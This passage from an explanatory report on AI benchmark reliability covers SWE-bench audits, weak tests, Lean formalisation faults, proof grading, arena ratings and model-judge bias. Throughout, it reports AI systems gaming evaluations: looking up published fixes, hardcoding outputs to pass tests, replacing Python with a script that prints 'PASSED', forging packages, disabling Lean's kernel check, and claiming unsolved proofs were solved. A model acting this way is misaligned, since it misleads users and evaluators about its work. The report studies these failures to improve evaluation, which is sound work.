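Eight months later the best score was 80.3%, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher then judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, less than five months after making it.

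Many faults were the familiar ones, overly strict tests and missing requirements. OpenAI also found misleading descriptions, and tests that covered so little of the request that an incomplete patch could pass. The two reviews differed most on inadequate test coverage, which the engineers picked as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

An earlier independent audit gave lenient tests much more weight. They were the most common fault in the 100 randomly chosen tasks it covered. Claude did much of the analysis, and the audit came out the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. In one task, people should be able to join a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so code that still requires one could pass. Another task has the opposite fault. The developers had written an "is not one of" check that behaved like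 "is one of", and their tests treat the mistake as correct, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

The difference may be partly due to how each audit chose its tasks. OpenAI's filter drew on failed attempts, which can reveal tests that are too strict but not tests that are too lenient, because a lenient test lets incorrect code pass.

Scale AI has since repaired the benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that they revised or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) in a review that took 23 engineers 404 hours. These 480 should not all be counted as broken, because for 223 of them the only individual change was to grading files. The most common fault in the task descriptions, affecting 141 tasks, was leaving out a requirement that the tests enforced.

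To check each repair, the team had a second engineer write a solution from the revised instructions alone, without having seen the original task or the reference patch. The team kept a repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In a sample of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every model configuration had failed 18 of the original versions. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%.

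### Wrong patches that pass

The engineers who repaired SWE-bench Pro discarded 33 tasks whose tests covered too little, rather than write new tests. It is unclear how many weak tests they missed.

Rajan measures how weak a task's tests are by having a language model try to write patches that pass them without solving the issue. Each patch that passes is run alongside the developers' fix on 6 to 12 inputs, and the task counts as vulnerable if the results differ. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (22.4%). The first version of the paper, in June 2026, reported 28.6%, but the tests for three of those tasks turned out to pass only with the real fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8% of tasks over three runs.

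Some of these patches are blatant. One, for a Django task about handling binary data from a database, returns the word "memoryview" whatever the data contain. Another checks which functions are calling it and applies the fix only inside the two tests.

For the headline rates, both attackers saw up to 30 lines of the real fix. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix may still be good. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the issue describes, the rates were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

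An attacker shows what the tests would let through. Estimating how often ordinary attempts pass with a wrong patch requires patches from models that were trying to solve the task, and the studies that used them disagree:

- The SWE-ABS project's stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, or 19.8%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026).
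- In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a model wrote new tests to tell each passing patch from the reference patch, and succeeded for 26.8% of them.
- Rajan examined 873 passing patches from another collection of tasks, which another team had used to train a coding model. Model reviewers judged 6.9% to be wrong.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as wrong. Of Rajan's 873 patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input the issue described. Most of the differences in that smaller group were harmless, such as a different order or format. Counting every difference from the reference as an error therefore gives a much higher rate. Rajan's 6.9% has a weakness too, because no person checked the reviewers' verdicts. None of these studies tests whether the project's maintainers would accept the patch, which is a harder standard.

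Stronger tests can also reject correct programs. The SWE-ABS team found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference patch, and had to revise or remove those tests. In Rajan's experiments, a language model wrote tests to block known wrong patches, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the developers' own fix. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that test suites tend to accept wrong programs, whereas answer checkers tend to reject right answers. Their conclusion about test suites fits HumanEval well, but in SWE-bench and its successors both errors are common, sometimes in the same task.

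Weak tests also remained in SWE-bench Pro after its repair. Rajan tried to get wrong patches past the tests for 100 tasks from the new version and succeeded on 23. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

### Looking up the answer

A correct patch can be misleading evidence of a model's reasoning ability if the model found the patch instead of working it out. Coding agents (models with tools for running commands and editing files) often have internet access, and the fix for an old public issue is usually easy to find online. It may also be in the project's version history on the same machine.

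*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes a June 2026 study by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. A second model read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting, without being told which had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix. Across all attempts, Opus had found the published fix on the web in 57% and in the version history in 9%.

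Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, and OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newer Claude models.

A model that looks up an answer may still be able to work it out. Opus 4.8 solved about 637 tasks with open access and apparently looked up the fix for about 400 of them, or 63%. Without access it solved only about 100 fewer, so it could probably solve around three quarters of the looked-up tasks unaided. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in another leading model, which copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, about two thirds. Looking up answers did raise the scores considerably.

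The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Jain notes that the model tried to cheat more often when instructed to keep working without stopping. Cursor's figures also don't carry over directly to the scores companies publish. Anthropic's own result for Opus 4.8, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, was 69.2%, closer to Cursor's restricted score than to its open one. An 18-point gap between two results for the same model on the same benchmark is larger than the gap between many rival models.

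### What laboratories report in late 2026

Anthropic's November 2026 results for its leading model do not include SWE-bench (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). The coding scores are 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2. OpenAI's September coding results for GPT-6 Astra included 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1 and about 58% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (InfoQ, 2026).

Newer benchmarks address the old faults in several ways. One is to write new tasks, as DeepSWE does, so that models have no published fix to remember or find. DeepSWE's full title, as cited in the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), includes the phrase "original, long-horizon engineering tasks". *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can repair security flaws, keeps some tasks private and uses verifiers that reject the known public patch.

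Evaluators can also control the environment in which an agent works. In the repaired SWE-bench Pro, an agent can reach nothing online except the model that drives it, and the grader applies the finished patch to a fresh copy of the project. The original grader ran on the machine the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could therefore replace Python itself with a script that prints "PASSED" and get full marks without touching the project's code. After internet access was blocked, some agents that couldn't download a software package forged one. Those attempts passed on the agent's machine but failed on the fresh copy.

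According to Anthropic, FrontierCode checks whether a model can pass difficult tasks while also meeting the standards of high-quality production code. Test suites can't catch poor code quality on their own, because badly written code can still behave correctly.

Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks for agents to carry out by typing commands, needs regular repair. Version 2.0 went through human review and deliberate attacks before release, but Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks within months of release. In sixteen, the tests didn't match the instructions. For example, one checker required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions never said. The other twelve had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website, which no review before release could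 have caught.

The repairs raised some scores by more than ten points, but an agent scoring 70% would typically have gained about five, and the two weakest agents' scores fell. Time limits also affected scores, and more than half of the failed attempts on the repaired version ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored 20 points lower with one set of tools than with another, but the gap closed when it had more time with both.

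These designs seem to help against weak tests too. Rajan's attacks produced a wrong patch that passed the tests for 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks, and for only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1. In one of those two, a Lean proof passed because the submission had switched off the kernel's check.

It is much less clear how many wrong patches pass the tests in practice. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from the five top models on DeepSWE and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Another project, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined on the same benchmark. The two used different models and attempts, and Rajan's rule was deliberately strict. A patch counted as wrong only if it behaved differently on a stated requirement and three model reviews found it wrong.

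## Does a correct final answer show correct reasoning?

A correct answer is evidence of correct reasoning, but the evidence is weaker if flawed reasoning could easily produce the same answer. One example is the earlier coin question, about the chance of getting more heads than tails in eleven tosses. A model could count twelve possible totals of heads, from 0 to 11, see that six of them mean more heads than tails, and conclude that the probability is 6/12, or 1/2. That answer is right, but the reasoning wrongly treats the totals as equally likely, when 462 sequences have six heads and only one has eleven. For ten tosses, the same reasoning gives 5/11, or about 45%, but the true probability is about 38%.

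A model could also reach 1/2 in other unsound ways. It could work out the cases of one toss and three tosses, get 1/2 both times and assume that the pattern continues. The pattern does continue, but the model hasn't shown why. Two counting errors could also cancel. If the model counts 452 sequences with six heads instead of 462, and 340 with seven heads instead of 330, the total is still 1,024. Or the model could guess, since 1/2 is what many people would say about a fair coin without thinking.

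An answer checker gives all of these a 1. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the aim is to reward valid reasoning. In one logic benchmark they describe, models had to find the rule behind a set of labelled examples. The checker tested only the labels, and some models trained on it learned to list the labels one by one without finding a rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

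### Why test designers like awkward answers

A blind guess is right one time in four on a question with four options, and one time in 1,000 on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Ten independent guesses will include the right answer 94% of the time for a four-option question, compared with 1% of the time for an AIME problem.

Guessing also inflates scores. If a model knows the answer to a share s of four-option questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is s + (1 − s)/4, so a score of 70% means it knew only 60%. For the same score on AIME, the correction is about 0.03 percentage points. Test designers prefer answers that are hard to guess because a correct one almost always means the model did some relevant work.

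That work may still fall far short of a solution. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for all positive integers k such that

(1/(n+1)) · [C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k]

is a whole number for every positive integer n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Setting n = 2 gives (2 + 2^k)/3, which is a whole number exactly when k is even. That rules out every odd k and makes "all even k" an obvious guess. The guess is correct, and an answer checker would give it full marks. But proving that every even k works for every n is most of the problem, and the olympiad's graders want the proof.

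### When experts graded the whole proof

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven reasoning models write full proofs for all six USAMO problems, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model attempted each problem four times. Two experts with olympiad experience graded the proofs for each problem, scoring each proof out of seven.

Seven of the eleven models averaged less than 5% of the 42 points available. The best, a version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the competition, averaged 12.6 points. No model averaged more than 0.3 out of 7 on Problem 5. The strongest of these models were already close to full marks on AIME.

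Flawed logic was the most common fault. Models often checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general, which can be enough to get the right answer when only the final number is graded. On Problem 5, the model QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but boxed only "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame this on training that rewards boxed answers. The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

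Bad reasoning behind right answers explains only part of the gap between AIME and USAMO scores. USAMO problems are also harder, and on many of them the models never found a workable approach. Nearly all the points came from the two easiest problems.

These results went out of date within months. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems for 35 points out of 42. OpenAI reported the same score for one of its models. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, and people graded them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites the Google announcement and a paper titled "Gemini 2.5 pro capable of winning gold at imo 2025", about a model that had averaged 10.3 points on the USAMO a few months earlier.

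### How proofs are graded now

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate grading. Several of the USAMO researchers did this a year later in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026), which asks for complete proofs of 382 competition problems that have a final answer. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, first compares the final answer with the key, then checks that each step of the proof follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. A solution counts only if it passes both checks. Comparing the answers first filters out many bad proofs, which helps because the grader is weaker than several of the models it grades.

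GPT-5.6 Sol passed both checks on 93.4% of the problems, GPT-5.4 on 86.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 72.0%. The automatic verdicts were right on 93.5% of a sample of 200 solutions, judging by GPT-5.4's assessment of the full proofs and a manual review of the disagreements. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore come from grading errors.

The second check matters most when models skip difficult steps or assert them without proof. When the researchers asked for proofs as short as possible, success rates fell by a median of 10.9 points because models took these shortcuts. Checking only the final answer would not detect these gaps.

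Subtle errors are still hard for models to grade. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and planted errors in them, each meant to lower the grade by a certain number of points. Two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 language models tested agreed with the human grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other. This is consistent with the 93.5%, since giving partial credit to a deliberately damaged proof is much harder than making a yes-or-no decision on a problem with a known answer.

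Two correct proofs can also differ greatly in how useful they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortest versions another model could produce without changing the argument. Across models, accuracy was only weakly related to how concise the proofs were, how much calculation they needed or how easy they were to follow. When the researchers included wrong proofs in these comparisons, the most accurate models mostly did worse relative to the others. This happened because the other models' wrong proofs were often simple and elegant, which suggests that a proof that reads well may leave out the hard part.

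### Checking each step

Scoring each step is an obvious way to catch bad reasoning behind a right answer. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2023 in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems, and the team used those labels to train a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a new solution. The team then used it to choose among many solutions to each problem, as Cobbe and colleagues had done with their ranking network. The chosen solutions reached the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a network trained only on whether final answers were correct.

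Answer checks remained the standard training reward, although it seemed natural to train models on step scores too. One reason is that step labels take a lot of expert time and aren't very reliable. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in the OpenAI dataset are wrong.

A bigger problem is that a step score is only a neural network's prediction, so a model in training can learn to write steps that score well without being valid. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which rewording a model's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained, which suggests that the network was rewarding style. In another, a small model trained on such scores fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K. A process reward model also becomes less accurate as training goes on, because the model being trained starts to write differently from the examples the reward model learned from. Comparing a final answer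 with an answer key is crude, but rewording the solution can't change the result.

### What Lean certifies

Lean also checks every step, but by fixed rules. A Lean file states a theorem in Lean's own language and then gives a proof, and the kernel confirms that the proof establishes that statement. It can't confirm that the statement is the one its author had in mind. Here is a theorem that Lean accepts:

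```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (n : ℕ) : 3 - n ≥ 0 := by omega
```

In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (ℕ), which include no negatives, stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The statement that 3 − n ≥ 0 for every n in ℕ is therefore true, and its proof by `omega`, a routine for simple arithmetic, is valid. But a reader might take the statement to mean that if you have 3 pounds and spend n, you can never be in debt, which is false in ordinary arithmetic because 3 − 5 = −2. Lean similarly defines division by zero and the real square root of a negative number as 0.

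The same convention can make a true statement false. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give an example from a benchmark called FormalMath. Let M be the set of numbers a² + 1, and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to prove that N contains all of M and something more. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which changes the first few members of N:

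| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

M begins 2, 5, 10, 17. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of these numbers and also 1. In the Lean version, N does not contain 2, so the statement is false and no model can prove it.

Changing the order of words in a statement can do as much damage as an arithmetic error. According to the extreme value theorem, a continuous function f on a suitable set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, has some point x where f(x) is at least as large as f(y) for every y. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a Lean version with the order reversed, so that for every y there is some x with f(x) at least as large as f(y). This version is trivial because x can be y itself.

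Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot. One problem in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, concerns a sequence whose shortest repeating period is N. Its Lean version assumed that no number below N is a period. But 0 always counts as a period, because shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so the assumption can never be true. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a model could prove the theorem in a few lines without solving the problem.

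*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test for contradictory assumptions in a theorem. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and checks whether the old proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory. The project added the test after finding such a contradiction in a statement about Fresnel integrals that had already passed a review of its translation back into ordinary language.

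### Faults in formal benchmarks

To see how common such faults are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, such as a subtraction that might stop at zero. In 398 cases the checks proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding numbers that contradict the theorem.

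Neither figure is an error rate, because the 13 versions overlap, so one fault can be counted several times, and many warnings are harmless. A language model dismissed about a third of the warnings for one benchmark, ProverBench, without dismissing any that the researchers had confirmed. Half of the 398 proven faults also come from ProverBench and are all of one type, in which a file introduces a fact without proof. A model could cite such a fact instead of proving it.

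These faults can move scores in either direction. Two theorem-proving models solved none of 20 problems with proven faults. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. The faulty versions had been impossible to solve, so they had counted against any model that attempted them. In ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises, some statements were weaker than the originals, and pass rates fell once people repaired them. Both kinds of fault can occur in the same benchmark and partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is little evidence that the benchmark is free of them.

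The software around the kernel can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20, a bug in a search command called `apply?` could make Lean report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, depended on this bug. The Lean community has since fixed it and released Comparator, a separate program that checks finished proofs and restricts the axioms they may use.

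An unexpectedly easy proof is often the first sign that a problem was badly translated into formal language. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, but nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### Proofs that few people can referee

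Machine checking is most valuable when a proof is too long or strange for people to check in a reasonable time. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that came with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

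Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, called the paper impossible to read without AI. She had to ask OpenAI's Astra model what one central part of the construction achieved, and the model pieced the answer together from claims throughout the paper. Before proof checkers, a result like this would have remained in doubt until specialists had worked through it. Because the Lean version showed that the argument holds, they could concentrate on understanding it.

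Seven weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns the determinant and the permanent of a matrix, whose formulas differ only in their signs. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant quickly using additions and multiplications. The question, open since the late 1970s, was whether it could do the same for the permanent.

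It can't. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix requires a number of operations that grows at least as fast as

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. Any fixed power of n can be written as 2^(k · log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k · log n however large k is, so no power of n is enough. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

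*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic's 70-page paper on VP ≠ VNP comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's with 440,000. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis released a few days earlier has 17.4 million lines. Nobody needs to read all of these lines, because the kernel has checked them. But 新智元 also notes that people still have to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one in the paper, with the same definitions and no extra assumptions. The VP ≠ VNP result has some added protection because the two companies took different routes, so a bad translation in one file would not affect the other proof.

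Comparing statements is far less work than refereeing a proof. An earlier set of results that OpenAI released in August 2026 included a list of the main theorems, giving each theorem's name in the Lean files and the axioms it uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader can therefore check twelve statements instead of 249 pages. In practice the reader must also check the definitions those statements use, which can be much longer than the statements.

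A proof can also rest on published results that nobody has put into Lean. The Lean version of the proof in *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper, at first assumed several results from the literature. The team had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend hours trying to break it, either by proving a stronger theorem than they thought possible or by finding a counterexample to one of the assumed results. The agent didn't prove a stronger theorem, but it found false claims in two of the published sources. The team then began replacing the assumed results with Lean proofs, one at a time, and read the main formal statements themselves.

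## How does checking differ from judgement by people or models?

A verifier compares an output with a standard set in advance. Much of what people want from a language model has no such standard. A program can't look up the right version of a sales presentation or a condolence letter, so evaluators ask people or other models which version is better.

### Votes from the public

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can compare language models. The research group LMSYS launched it in 2023, and a company now runs it under the name Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models, side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie or reject both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena has collected more than 82 million votes.

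The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each language model gets a rating R, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The software chooses the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. If A is rated 100 points above B, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one.

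The formula also predicts the win rate between two models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points above C and should win 76% of their comparisons. This works only if voters' preferences are consistent across pairs, which they may not be.

A model's rating is meaningful only in comparison with other models' ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change how often each model is predicted to beat another, so ratings can't show whether any of the answers are good. In one analysis of Arena votes, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each model and drops the "both are bad" votes. By contrast, a verified score of 70% means that a model solved 70% of a known set of tasks, regardless of how other models did.

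### Experts working blind

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, applies paired comparison to professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and are based on real work by people with an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours, and the result may be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a technical drawing.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beat or tied with a human professional's. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, scored 47.6%.

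Each comparison took more than an hour on average. With three outputs per task and three graders per output, each model needed 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time if graders did them one by one.

Even so, two experts agreed only 71% of the time, with full credit when both reached the same result and half credit when one picked a winner and the other called a tie. Picking a winner at random would score 50%. The team's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with the experts 66% of the time, about three quarters of the way from chance to the human level. It did worse on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own responses.

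The comparisons weren't perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

Other evaluators turn comparisons on these tasks into ratings. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* put Claude Opus 4.6 nearly 150 points ahead of GPT-5.2, which implies that it wins about 70% of their comparisons. Late in the year, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, each from a different company, were within ten points of each other. The margins of error were about 26 points, so their order could easily be due to chance.

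### Model judges and rubrics

A model judge is a language model that reads a task and one or more responses, then rates them or picks the better one. It has no answer key, unlike the model-based checkers described earlier. A verdict takes seconds and costs far less than an hour of an expert's time.

A rubric splits the judgement into yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight. A language model usually decides which criteria a response meets. Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has three criteria:

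| Criterion | Weight | Does the response do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | Yes |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | No |
| Recommends putting ice on the burn | −4 | No |

The score is the total weight of the good things present and the bad things avoided, divided by the weight of all the items, with every weight counted as positive. In this example, it is (5 + 4)/12, or 75%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for medical and scientific questions. Experts write some rubrics, such as those that doctors wrote for HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 medical conversations. Language models write others.

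These methods can also be combined. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) grades GDPval tasks by giving a model judge a rubric and a human expert's work for comparison. Three small models tried as judges agreed with one another on 72.3% to 77.2% of verdicts.

### The methods side by side

| | Verifier | Public vote | Expert comparison | Model judge | Rubric with a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the standard comes from** | A key, tests or a formal statement | Each voter's preference | Professional experience | The judge's training and instructions | Written criteria, as the judge reads them |
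| **Does a repeat give the same result?** | Almost always | Another voter may disagree | Two GDPval experts agreed 71% of the time | Not always; the order of the answers can matter | Judges differ on difficult criteria |
| **Cost per verdict** | Usually very low | A visitor's time, and a rating needs many votes | Over an hour of expert time on GDPval | Low | Low, once someone has written the rubric |
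| **Sensitivity to style and length** | Mostly limited to notation | High | Moderate, and often appropriate | High | Can reward extra content |
| **Can it grade work beyond the grader's skill?** | Yes, if the standard is right | Poorly | Only to a limited extent | Only to a limited extent | In part, if an expert wrote the criteria |
| **Range of tasks** | Tasks with a definite result | Almost any conversation | Professional work | Almost anything a model can read | Tasks whose requirements someone can list |

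The ability to grade work beyond the grader's skill matters more as models improve. An answer checker can mark an olympiad solution without being able to solve the problem, because it has the answer key. Lean can check a proof that hardly anyone understands. A judge without a key has to find the mistakes itself, and stronger models' mistakes are harder to see. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model judging without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

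People can check a sample of a model judge's verdicts and correct for its errors. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no such correction can cut the number of human-checked answers needed by more than half.

### What sways a judge

Presentation affects public votes. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) reports that the ranking changed when the Arena team adjusted ratings for answer length and for formatting such as headings and lists. The adjustment adds style differences to the Bradley-Terry formula, which lets it attribute part of a win to length instead of to the model. It can't distinguish padding from useful detail, though, and some long answers are better because they explain more.

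Voters may also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* studies this using votes on fixed versions of models, and concludes that voters have become pickier. If standards rose equally for every model, the ratings should hardly move, because they only compare models with each other. There would instead be more votes for "both are bad".

Model judges have similar weaknesses. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, list three: position bias (favouring an answer because of where it appears), verbosity bias (favouring long answers) and self-preference. Evaluators can reduce position bias by showing each model's answer first in half the comparisons. A preference for polished writing is harder to remove. Feuer and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did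 not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Model judges did considerably better, especially at assessing facts, when they rated qualities such as accuracy separately, but members of the public didn't improve significantly.

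Some model judges even accept responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi cite *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues (not the AutoVerifier team), which measured how often judges marked responses with no real content as correct. The average was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Larger judges weren't reliably better at rejecting these responses.

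Gupta and Joshi class these judges as model-based verifiers. Such judges have a reference answer to compare with, so having one isn't enough to prevent the problem. A rule-based checker would normally reject such responses because it would find no answer to extract. Training a judge on examples of incomplete responses cut the rate to about 0.1%, but only for the kinds of input the researchers tested.

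### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel of judges should be more reliable than one judge if they make different mistakes. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the right answer.

Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

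effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. φ is 0 when the errors are unrelated, so that nine judges count as nine, and 1 when all the judges make exactly the same errors, so that they count as one. The measured value was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 votes. With the same correlation, even a very large panel would be worth only about 2.6.

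The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges had made errors at the same individual rates but independently, the vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

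Choosing judges from different companies didn't stop them from making similar errors. The two whose errors matched most closely were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

An "error" here means disagreeing with most people, and the test deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the result might be better than 72% on clearer questions. But the effective number of votes was also about two on RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses, one of which is known to be better. The panel was right 92.7% of the time there, and its best member 95.5%. All nine judges also showed some preference for the first response, although their instructions warned against it.

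Given these results, agreement between judges is only limited evidence that their verdicts are correct. The three judges in *Joules-to-GDP* agreed on about three quarters of verdicts, but some of that agreement may come from shared mistakes. Answer checkers can also share mistakes, such as rejecting the same unusual notation, but unlike with judges, anyone can trace such a mistake to a particular rule and fix it.

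### How far to trust an arena ranking

Companies could test several unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names and publish only the one they chose. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 such models from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release. Every rating includes some luck, so the highest of 27 ratings was probably inflated by luck.

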